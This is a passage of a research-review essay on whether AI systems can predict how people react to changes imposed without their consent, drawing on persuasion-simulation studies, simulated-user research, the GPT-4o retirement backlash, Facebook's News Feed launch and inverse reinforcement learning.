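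Researchers could first test a model on existing materials, such as those from Harari and Amir's PowerPoint experiment and Kessler and Leider's game. They would give the model the instructions for each version, have it forecast the average response, and score how well it predicted the differences between versions. A fair test would also need new experiments, because current models may have been trained on reports of the old ones. It would also have to include cases in which the way a change was made had no effect, because otherwise a model that always predicted resistance would score too well.

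Small changes in wording would make good test items for AI forecasts. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request ended with a reminder that people were free to refuse. People found this request less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one, and more of them complied with it. A model that judged messages only by how commanding they sounded would probably rate the polite version as the least threatening.

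Researchers should compare the forecasts with what people do as well as with what they say they would do. The experiments on control and defaults suggest that people can expect to mind an imposition more than they do, and language models learn largely from what people write, which includes these mistaken expectations. A model could therefore predict questionnaire answers about unrequested changes accurately and still overestimate how many people will undo a change, for example by moving a rescheduled meeting back to its original time.

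## Knowing an argument and predicting its effect on a person

An AI assistant that moved the office worker's meetings could defend the change very well by pointing out that she now has a free morning for writing and no clash on Thursday. She might agree with both points and still move the meetings back. Stating the arguments for a change, judging their quality and predicting whether they will persuade a particular person to accept it are separate abilities, and a system can be good at the first two but bad at the third.

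The force of an argument is how far it moves a given person at a given time. A good argument can have little force because the person already accepts it, is too busy to think about it or objects to something else. The office worker already prefers the new week and does not dispute the arguments for free mornings. She minds not having been asked, which those arguments do not address.

No published study appears to have tested whether models can predict how persuasive people will find arguments for a change someone has already imposed. Researchers have compared models with people in online debates, chatbot conversations and sales, and these comparisons provide indirect evidence about the calendar case.

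### Good arguments and convincing ones

Scholars disagree about what makes an argument good. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that some require an argument to reach its conclusion from premises people accept, some require it to help resolve a disagreement, and others judge it by whether it convinces people. By the last standard, an argument's quality is something like how convincing it is on average, but an argument that convinces most people can still fail to convince a particular person.

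Rescala and colleagues tested these abilities separately, using records from a defunct debating website. Voters recorded which side argued better, and which side they agreed with before and after reading the debate. GPT-4 picked the side that most voters found more convincing in 60.5% of debates, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%).

The researchers then described a voter's personal characteristics to GPT-4 and asked which side the voter agreed with after reading a debate on abortion, gay marriage or capital punishment. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for crowdworkers on the same task and 33.3% for guessing among the three possible answers. Without the debate, it predicted voters' earlier opinions with 42.8% accuracy. GPT-4 may therefore have relied mostly on the voter's characteristics and little on how the arguments affected the voter. GPT-4 is an old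 model, but the crowdworkers' score shows that people also find this kind of prediction hard.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a better record of which arguments persuade people. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta (Δ). The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers then had eight models play the poster and classify each reply separately as having changed the poster's view or not.

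Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. By design, half of the replies had persuaded the poster, so chance agreement was 50%. The models' kappas ranged from .079 for GPT-4o mini to .178 for GPT-5.5, so they were right about 54% to 59% of the time. The models agreed more with one another, with kappas from .190 to .548.

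The models erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster, accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a third. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict as an outside observer whether the poster had changed her mind, it judged only about 20% of the same replies persuasive. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give in, as chatbots often do when a user disagrees with them. A developer could therefore get one forecast by telling a model to play the office worker and a very different one by asking it what she would do.

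People and models also responded to some different features of the replies. Both were more often persuaded by long replies and replies with links. But posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary, while models were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies with confident words such as "certainly" persuaded posters more often, but these words made no detectable difference to models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models on average, but only about 1% of replies did this, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

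The low kappas may partly reflect limits of the data and the study design. A delta records one person's reaction on one day, and a poster who was moved only slightly may not have awarded one. Chen and colleagues gave the models no information about the posters beyond the posters' own writing, and did not test how well other people could predict the deltas. It is also easier for models to agree with each other than to predict a poster's reaction, because they read the same text, while the poster's reasons may include things she never wrote down.

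Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used more information about each person in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked for their views again. Six models each simulated every participant, using that person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

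The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had no relation to the participants' rankings. The average rank correlation was between −.04 and .02, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Participants also disagreed with one another, and often some ranked first a comment that others ranked last, so how convincing a comment was seems to have depended in large part on the reader. The models tended to put the same comments at the top whoever they were simulating.

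When Pohl and colleagues gave the six models each person's starting view, five showed no overall lean in their predictions of the final view, although their average errors were still 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting view, all six showed an overall lean. Demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference. Similarly, the most useful fact for a calendar assistant may be whether the office worker regards her schedule as hers to arrange, rather than her age or job title.

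The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. If models had the same error in predicting reactions to imposed changes, a simulation would show many mildly annoyed users when there would really be a few furious ones.

### Pushing back against an assistant

People who are told they are wrong often insist on their view even when the correction is sound. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested whether simulated users do the same. Huang searched a large collection of real chatbot conversations for moments when the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Language models then received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A separate model labelled both the real and simulated messages, counting a message as pushback if the user doubted or rejected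 what the assistant had said or insisted on the original position.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
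| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them. Luna, Huang's main simulator, pushed back equally often either way. Its reactions depended mostly on whether another model judged the assistant to be right. Luna pushed back after 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements when the assistant was right, and after 49% of challenges and 58% of endorsements when it was wrong. Real users pushed back only slightly more when the assistant was wrong.

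In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was mistaken instead of defending it.

The calendar case is most like the conversations in which the assistant was right, because the new week is better for the office worker. In those conversations, real users' pushback was about 12 points higher when the assistant challenged them than when it endorsed them, and Luna's was about 5 points higher. A simulator like Luna might therefore underestimate how much the office worker would object to a sound decision that goes against what she had arranged.

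Not all language models are insensitive to being contradicted. GPT-6.1 Sol responded more to disagreement than Luna did on the same conversations, and its remaining difference from real users could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to the real users' response to disagreement, though Huang tested them on only about 200 conversations. All three models still pushed back too often overall.

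Luna's result may be less extreme than the table suggests. After 21% of challenges, it wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request ("I meant ..."). Huang estimates that about half of these messages were Luna insisting on its request in different words. Counting that half as pushback would remove between about a third and three-fifths of the shortfall, and counting all of them would remove it entirely. Huang also did not assign challenges at random. Real users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge, a form of resistance that the figures miss because they cover only people who replied.

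### Customers who cooperate too readily

Companies often test AI agents on simulated customers, so it matters whether those customers are as difficult as real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, who played customers needing help with flights or shop orders, with 31 simulators given the same tasks. The same AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

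The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and stay polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When a conversation was going badly, people were more likely to write something like "This is ridiculous", while simulators more often tried another approach. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt to make one simulator more realistic. Some of its behaviour improved, but it resembled people less overall.

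Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers could overstate or understate how well an agent did with real people. The agent succeeded with Americans only 39% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, but 31% of the time on tasks it never completed in simulation. Chance may explain part of the second gap, because the researchers picked those tasks after the agent had failed them five times in a row, and it would probably have done better on some of them with another try. The simulation's average error was about 20 percentage points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and about 12 for white speakers of Standard American English.

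People in both studies were playing assigned parts. Someone told to return a lamp can get annoyed with an agent, but she can't lose interest in the lamp halfway through. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of these conversations.

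Liang Chen stopped a sample of 374 conversations at several points and had a model write the parent's next message, given the conversation so far and a profile of the family. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying. Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In the same group, the parent seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

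The simulator also overstated how well sales pressure works. After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones suggested that the parent was considering buying. When the agent pushed to close the sale, real parents resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated parents 10.7%. An agent trained on these simulated parents would learn to overestimate the effect of pushing.

Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient cut the shortfall in resistance among non-buyers from 11.6 percentage points to 1.7, but it also made the simulator resist too much when playing parents who went on to buy. On a scale of interest from 0 to 4, the simulator had originally overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 points and buyers' by 0.09. With the instruction, it overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.10 and understated buyers' by 0.19. The gap between the two errors barely changed,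 from 0.30 to 0.29.

Liang Chen treats that gap as a failure to imitate people who lose interest, but some gap would appear even with the best possible simulator. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one has savings and will buy, while the other has just lost his job, hasn't mentioned it, and won't buy. The buyer's next message scores 3 for interest, and the non-buyer's scores 1. Nothing in the conversation distinguishes them, so a good simulator would average 2 for both. It would understate the buyer's interest by 1 and overstate the non-buyer's by 1, and making it express more or less interest overall would not remove that gap of 2. The errors after the new instruction look much like this, with one positive and one negative. The original errors were both positive, which suggests that the simulator was also overstating interest in general.

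### People and their simulated twins

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of an AI system without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted AI to behave.

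People and their simulated twins both tended to prefer answers that were longer, more specific and more flattering, and to a similar degree. They also ranked the four systems almost identically overall, with correlations of .98 and .99 in two versions of the simulation. High correlations are easy to get with only four systems, but the shared preferences are good evidence that a simulator can respond to a feature of a message much as people do.

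The twins were much worse at matching individual participants. When GPT-4o read a participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite system 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it held the conversations itself, it was right 32% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, so their inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

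The twins also behaved differently from people as conversations went on. Kirk and colleagues had a model score users' messages from 1 to 10 for flattery and needless agreement, and people averaged 1.2 while their twins averaged 3.4. When a real user became more flattering, the AI system's next message tended to be more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, the system's next message tended to be less flattering. A simulation could therefore predict reactions to a single message fairly well and still predict reactions over a week of messages badly. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the prompt was simple, so newer methods may do better at both.

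Their results are compatible with Luna's failure because the two studies varied different things. Models may match people's preferences about how an answer is written but not their reactions to being contradicted. A developer who tested a simulator only on style could get good results and learn nothing about how well it simulates people's reactions to disagreement.

### Three explanations for the errors

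The curse of knowledge is the difficulty that well-informed people have in ignoring what they know when they predict how people who know less will behave. If simulators have a similar difficulty, their errors should occur mainly where the model knows a fact that the person doesn't, and limiting the knowledge they use should reduce those errors. Luna's habit of correcting the user it was playing fits this explanation well.

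Huang tested the idea by telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then disputed 41% of endorsements of mistaken positions, down from 57%. But it still disputed 52% of mistaken challenges, compared with 54% before, although a knowledge limit should have reduced those disputes too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instruction to react to agreement rather than from the knowledge limit. The curse of knowledge also explains little about the office worker, who can see both weeks and knows as much about them as the assistant.

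Liang Chen favours the explanation that models are trained to be cooperative. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and keep a conversation moving, and a model with those habits may play every customer as someone who wants to be helped. Simulators would then show too little resistance nearly everywhere. The polite customers in Zhou and colleagues' study fit this explanation, as do the simulated parents who asked about the price. It doesn't explain why four of Huang's five simulators pushed back more than real users did, or why some models in Chen and colleagues' study rejected too many replies while playing the poster.

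If this training were the main cause, a model's simulations should also get worse as the training proceeds. Pohl and colleagues tested published versions of the OLMo 3 models from successive stages of training and found no general trend in accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they measured accuracy, not agreeableness. A model's cooperativeness may also depend on the role it plays. A model playing a customer has a task to complete, while one playing someone in an argument has a claim to check, and training for helpfulness might make it eager to do both.

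If simulators fail because they lack private facts about someone, such as their savings, mood or past experiences, they should be roughly right on average but wrong about individuals, and the right facts about a person should improve their predictions. Pohl and colleagues' models improved sharply when they were given a person's starting view. Kirk and colleagues' twins ranked the systems correctly but often missed an individual's favourite, and Liang Chen's simulator could not identify which parents should lose interest. But missing facts can't easily explain why the simulated parents were too keen as a group, or why Luna gave more weight to accuracy than to disagreement.

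Each of these explanations may account for different errors, and each suggests a different remedy. An assistant that predicts too much cooperation needs different training or a correction to its average predictions. One that lacks private facts needs to ask for them. If the office worker's reaction depends on something she has never entered in her calendar, using a larger model to read the calendar won't reveal it.

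### From arguments to imposed changes

All of this evidence concerns arguments, disagreement or sales pressure. No one in these studies changed a person's situation without asking, and the posters on ChangeMyView had even invited people to challenge them. Someone who dislikes a reply can ignore it, but the office worker must either live with her new schedule or spend ten minutes undoing it.

The sales conversations come closest, because the agent put pressure on people who had money at stake. But parents could end the pressure by not replying, and Liang Chen did not measure whether they felt anyone was limiting their choices. Parents who wrote "Busy" may have been feeling reactance or may have had no time to talk.

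There is some direct evidence that disagreement from an AI can cause reactance. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that people reported more reactance towards a chatbot that kept to its own position than towards one that adapted to theirs (2.75 against 2.09). Compliments from the chatbot made no detectable difference. If people feel reactance when software merely disagrees with them, a simulator that doesn't account for disagreement might also fail to predict their reaction when software acts on its differing opinion, though nobody has tested this.

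Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to rate the acceptability of ways an AI system could learn their preferences. Participants gave methods that ask people directly 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history. This suggests that people like to be consulted about how a system learns from them, though they were judging ways of collecting information, not changes to their calendars.

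There is fairly strong evidence that a system can know the arguments for a change and still predict badly how people will react to it. The evidence is much weaker on whether the system would overestimate or underestimate their resistance. Simulated customers resisted too little, while most of Huang's simulated chatbot users resisted too much, so a developer can't assume that models will always underestimate objections to an imposed change.

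Huang's method could help settle the question. Researchers would need records of an assistant making similar changes, sometimes after asking and sometimes without. They could give a simulator each record up to the moment the user noticed the change and have it write or choose what the user did next. They would then check whether the simulator predicted how much more often real users undid the imposed changes than the ones they had agreed to. Randomly deciding when the assistant asks would make the comparison fairer, since assistants may otherwise ask first about the changes people are most likely to reject.

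## What happened when companies changed products without asking users

Software companies often change a product for millions of people at once without asking them. These cases show how real customers react when they have something to lose, which most of the experiments and simulations don't. One of the largest protests began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with GPT-5.

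### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and retired eight older models at the same time, including GPT-4o, the previous default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave no advance notice. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Developers could still connect the older models to other programs through OpenAI's API.

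Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. On 8 August, chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it again.

The model's supporters won no further concessions. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in late September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed a different model answering them when a conversation turned emotional or sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said it was retiring the model because newer ones now offered more of the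 warmth and creative help people had missed, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

This time OpenAI did not back down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that signatures on an old petition had passed 20,000 and some users had built their own substitutes. More than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October the petition had 23,930 signatures, but the movement was asking for less. Some supporters now wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or at least promise not to delete them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API too.

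In November 2026, users also complained about the coming retirement of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Notice gives people time to prepare but leaves the decision with the company, so they may still feel reactance. Users may also have disliked the replacement, which fans of GPT-5.6 called inferior.

### Rights and grief in the protest posts

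*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled its themes. About 27% of posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% showed dependence on it for work or other practical purposes, and some showed both.

Lai then tested whether people who complained of lost choice protested differently from the others. Lai used lists of words and phrases to sort the posts by how strongly they described a loss of choice, with words such as "forced" and "dictated" in the top category. Lai used other lists to identify two kinds of protest, one about rights, consent and having a say, and one about grief, friendship and betrayal.

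| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Strongly coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts with strongly coercive language were more than three times as likely to mention rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai describes this as consistent with "a reactance-like mechanism". This is some evidence that people who felt forced had a different complaint from people who missed a companion. If they had been angrier about everything, we would expect more talk of betrayal too.

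But the 51.6% is only 16 of 31 posts. If the posts are independent, the margin of error runs from about 35% to 68%, well above 15%. They may not be independent, because the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them, and one account wrote 79 posts. The figure for grief is even weaker, because 12.9% is only four of the 31 posts, too few to rule out a rate twice as high as in the other posts.

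The word lists may have counted the same phrase as both coercive language and rights language, since Lai's examples include "removed without consent" for the first and "consent" for the second. The lists also missed most complaints about choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that human readers found about 340 posts describing an explicit or coercive loss of choice. The lists flagged 72 posts, and the readers agreed with about 42 of those. The comparison group therefore included around 300 posts that were complaints about choice. Repeating the comparison with the human labels would be a better test and would involve far more than 31 posts.

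### Lost choice, lost quality and attachment

For many protesters, it isn't clear that the change was beneficial. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much some features of GPT-4o mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". A model that is better in most ways can still be worse for a particular person. One user whom Willison quotes accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be stronger at coding and complex reasoning, but relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and emotional nuance. Someone like that would have declined GPT-5 if given the choice, whereas the office worker preferred her new week.

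Users can also protest out of attachment, without any reactance. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A person who loses something like a friend grieves even if the company asked her first, and a better replacement doesn't help.

Other complaints were about the decision itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, calling this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. These complaints fit Brehm's theory well, since users had lost the menu they used to choose their model. But the second user also disliked the new model itself, calling GPT-5 nauseating. The clearest evidence of reactance would come from people who preferred GPT-5 and protested anyway, but Lai's categories don't separate them from other protesters.

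After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, people who had only wanted the choice back might have been satisfied without using it, while those who missed the model would have returned to it. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% therefore seems to suggest that few people wanted the model itself. However, a petition that QbitAI describes objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The second objection matters because if, for example, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

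Losing GPT-4o might also have been good for some of the people who wanted it most. Shortly before the change, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A user who depended on it too heavily might be better off without it and still never choose to give it up. Evidence of such cases isn't evidence that people resist changes they would have chosen.

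### Seven models that few people defended

OpenAI retired seven other models on the same day as GPT-4o, 7 August, and also without notice. They included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and o3, a reasoning model. Some people missed them, and one post in Lai's collection praises o3's creativity alongside GPT-4o's. But Willison identified the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint, and Altman mentioned no other model in his first concession. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and three other older models from ChatGPT in February 2026, the petitions and the vigil were again about GPT-4o.

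If not being asked were enough to cause a large protest, users of the other models should have campaigned too. Brehm's theory is consistent with the difference, because reactance depends on how much the lost freedom matters. Attachment can also explain it, because people are less likely to befriend a model they use for hard calculations. Lost quality might be another explanation. Conversations with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that also reasons before answering, and o3 users may have found the replacement an improvement.

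The removal of the other models may also have seemed calmer partly because far fewer people used them. Many people had never switched from the default model, GPT-4o. If one user in a thousand protests, a model with 100 million users produces 100,000 protesters and a model with one million produces 1,000, whom reporters may not notice. A fair comparison would require the number of complaints per user. OpenAI also restored several of the other models within days, before their users had much time to organise.

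### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook made a similar mistake in September 2006, when it had about 10 million users. Until then, people visited their friends' profiles one at a time to see what was new. The News Feed collected those updates on one page, and Facebook switched it on overnight. The largest protest group had 284,000 members by 6 September and more than 744,000 within days, according to The Harvard Crimson. Ruchi Sanghvi, who worked on the feature, later said that about 10% of users had threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*).

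People probably felt less strongly than the group's size suggests. Joining took a click, and the News Feed itself brought in members by announcing each new one to that person's friends with a link to join, according to a Saylor Academy textbook.

They objected to the change itself as well as to not being asked. Ben Parr, the student who started the group, objected to "everyone automatically knowing what we update", according to InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes*. *Privacy as information access and illusory control* (Hoadley, Xu and colleagues, 2010) notes that the News Feed showed friends only what they could already see. But information that takes effort to find is more private in practice than information delivered to everyone, so users had lost some privacy. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and added privacy controls, though users still couldn't turn the feed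 off, according to Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed*.

Facebook use reportedly grew after the News Feed launched. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* (2006) cites estimates from the web traffic company Alexa that page views had been flat all year and then rose by over 40% in a month. Fewer people visited in September than in August, so the rise seems to have come from each visitor viewing more pages. Traffic also varied with the seasons, and some of the extra page views must have come from people reading and joining protest groups on Facebook. The long-term evidence is more persuasive, since more than 1.5 billion people used the News Feed every day ten years later.

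### Protesting and staying

ChatGPT also kept growing during the protest over GPT-4o. Four days after the launch, Turley told Heath in an interview for The Verge that usage and growth were "looking great" (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*). Altman told reporters that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours. But API customers had kept the old models, so their spending doesn't show how people reacted to losing them.

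One explanation for the gap between protest and use is that they came from different people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If a million had left in protest, the total would have fallen by about 0.14%, which a few days of ordinary growth could offset. Turley warned that aggregate data might not show how the most committed users felt.

The same people may also protest and stay. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of change). Relatively few of the #keep4o posts described moving to another service. Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so leaving ChatGPT would have meant giving up any chance of getting it back. Facebook's users had reason to stay because their friends were there.

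A third possibility is that people came to like the change, which may explain some of the News Feed's later success. But Facebook added privacy controls within days, and millions of people who joined later had never known the site without the feed, so their use is not evidence that the original protesters changed their minds. In *What backlash?*, Hempel (2010) found that a later controversy did not affect Facebook's growth either, which suggests that growth is a poor measure of resentment. It is harder to say what a system that learns values from behaviour should conclude from continued use.

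### What the companies expected

Both companies failed to foresee the protests. According to Platformer, OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy to get a better model. Turley said users had told the company "very consistently" that they would love ChatGPT to choose the right model for them. GPT-5 did that, and it may have been what most people wanted. OpenAI also expected some users to care about the old models, and Turley said it kept those models for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. He said its mistake was not realising how many of these users were on cheaper plans.

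OpenAI misjudged the reaction even though it knew about users' attachment and the arguments for the change. Altman said the company had been tracking attachment closely for about a year. But Turley was surprised that people felt so strongly about one model rather than about ChatGPT as a whole, partly because he believed GPT-5 had fixed much of what people criticised in GPT-4o.

Facebook's forecast went wrong in a similar way. Sanghvi said that the idea for the News Feed came from watching people click from profile to profile and looking for ways to make that easier. "We all loved it internally," Zuckerberg recalled, and the team expected users to be "really excited". The team used people's behaviour to infer what they wanted to do, apparently correctly, but misjudged how they would respond when Facebook rearranged the site to help them do it. A preference model that learned only about outcomes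 would make a similar error.

These are recollections, though, and surprise is a more flattering explanation than indifference. Memories of the launch are also unreliable. Chris Cox, another member of the News Feed team, recalled waking up to a protest group with more than a million members, but counts from the time put the main group at 284,000 on its first full day. Accounts also differ on what the team predicted. Adweek reported in 2006 that Zuckerberg and the team firmly believed page views would eventually rise, while in Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook’s News Feed is 10*, Zuckerberg recalled that they had not discussed page views before the launch.

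AI forecasts should be compared with human ones, such as those made by the people running these products. These two cases set too low a standard for that comparison, because they are famous partly for how badly the companies misjudged users' reactions. Companies get no coverage when they correctly predict that nobody will mind a new menu, or when they foresee a protest and cancel the change. A fair comparison would need forecasts written down before every change, including routine ones.

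### The changes that never make the news

The same selection also affects what the cases can show about how common resistance is. Suppose companies impose 1,000 changes in a year and ten of them cause protests large enough to report. Someone who studied only the news would see resistance in every case, even though the other 990 changes caused no large protest.

The evidence in each case leaves out most of the people affected. Lai's study covers 381 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, whose owners chose to post under a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return. People who were pleased with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and those who were annoyed but busy, or who quietly moved to another service, would not appear either. We therefore can't tell from the posts whether resentment was rare or widespread.

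Neither OpenAI nor Facebook randomly offered the change to some users and imposed it on others. Users moved to GPT-5 without being asked lost both GPT-4o and the chance to decide, so counting complaints can't separate the effects of the two losses. OpenAI could have separated them with a staged release, moving one random group to GPT-5 without asking and giving another the choice to switch. A fair comparison would have to count everyone given the choice, including those who declined, because people who accept are likely to be those who wanted the new model anyway.

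## What a refusal tells a system that learns values from behaviour

When a user undoes something an assistant did, an assistant that learns from her behaviour has to work out what she objected to, just as a company does when it counts complaints. A wrong answer affects how it acts for her afterwards. If it takes the ten minutes the office worker spent dragging everything back as proof that she prefers her old schedule, it will stop freeing her mornings, even when she asks for a better one.

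### Inferring values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning values from behaviour. These methods search for a reward function, which scores outcomes, that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a high score. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes people choose the best option or nearly the best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge that assumption, partly because people have limited resources for making decisions.

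Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a common formula for "nearly the best":

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r) over all the options)

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she almost always picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models.

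The formula can turn many kinds of behaviour into evidence, as long as the developer specifies what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the learner infers that she preferred stopping it to letting it continue. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes this list of alternatives directly, so the developer may get it wrong. If the office worker was choosing between her old schedule and the new one, moving her meetings back means she prefers the old one. But if she was choosing between arranging her own schedule and accepting one that someone else arranged, moving them back reveals little about which schedule she likes.

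In an assistance game, the machine works with the person instead of only watching her. Both receive her reward, but only she knows what it is. The machine therefore benefits from learning what she wants, including by asking, and she benefits from teaching it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this and knew nothing else about her would guess that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that knows she is teaching it can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The office worker may also be teaching the assistant to leave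 her calendar alone when she moves back even the meetings whose new times she likes.

Until recently, researchers could solve such games only in very simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they want. If the assistant builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. Players needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

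For simplicity, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that a player's actions depend only on the current state of the game and the house she wants, not on what happened earlier. They also assume that a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, so no player in their model breaks a block because she wanted to build that wall herself. These assumptions probably do little harm with players who expect an assistant to build alongside them, but a calendar assistant that relied on them could not distinguish a user declining a change it offered from a user rejecting a change it made without asking.

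### One refusal and two conclusions

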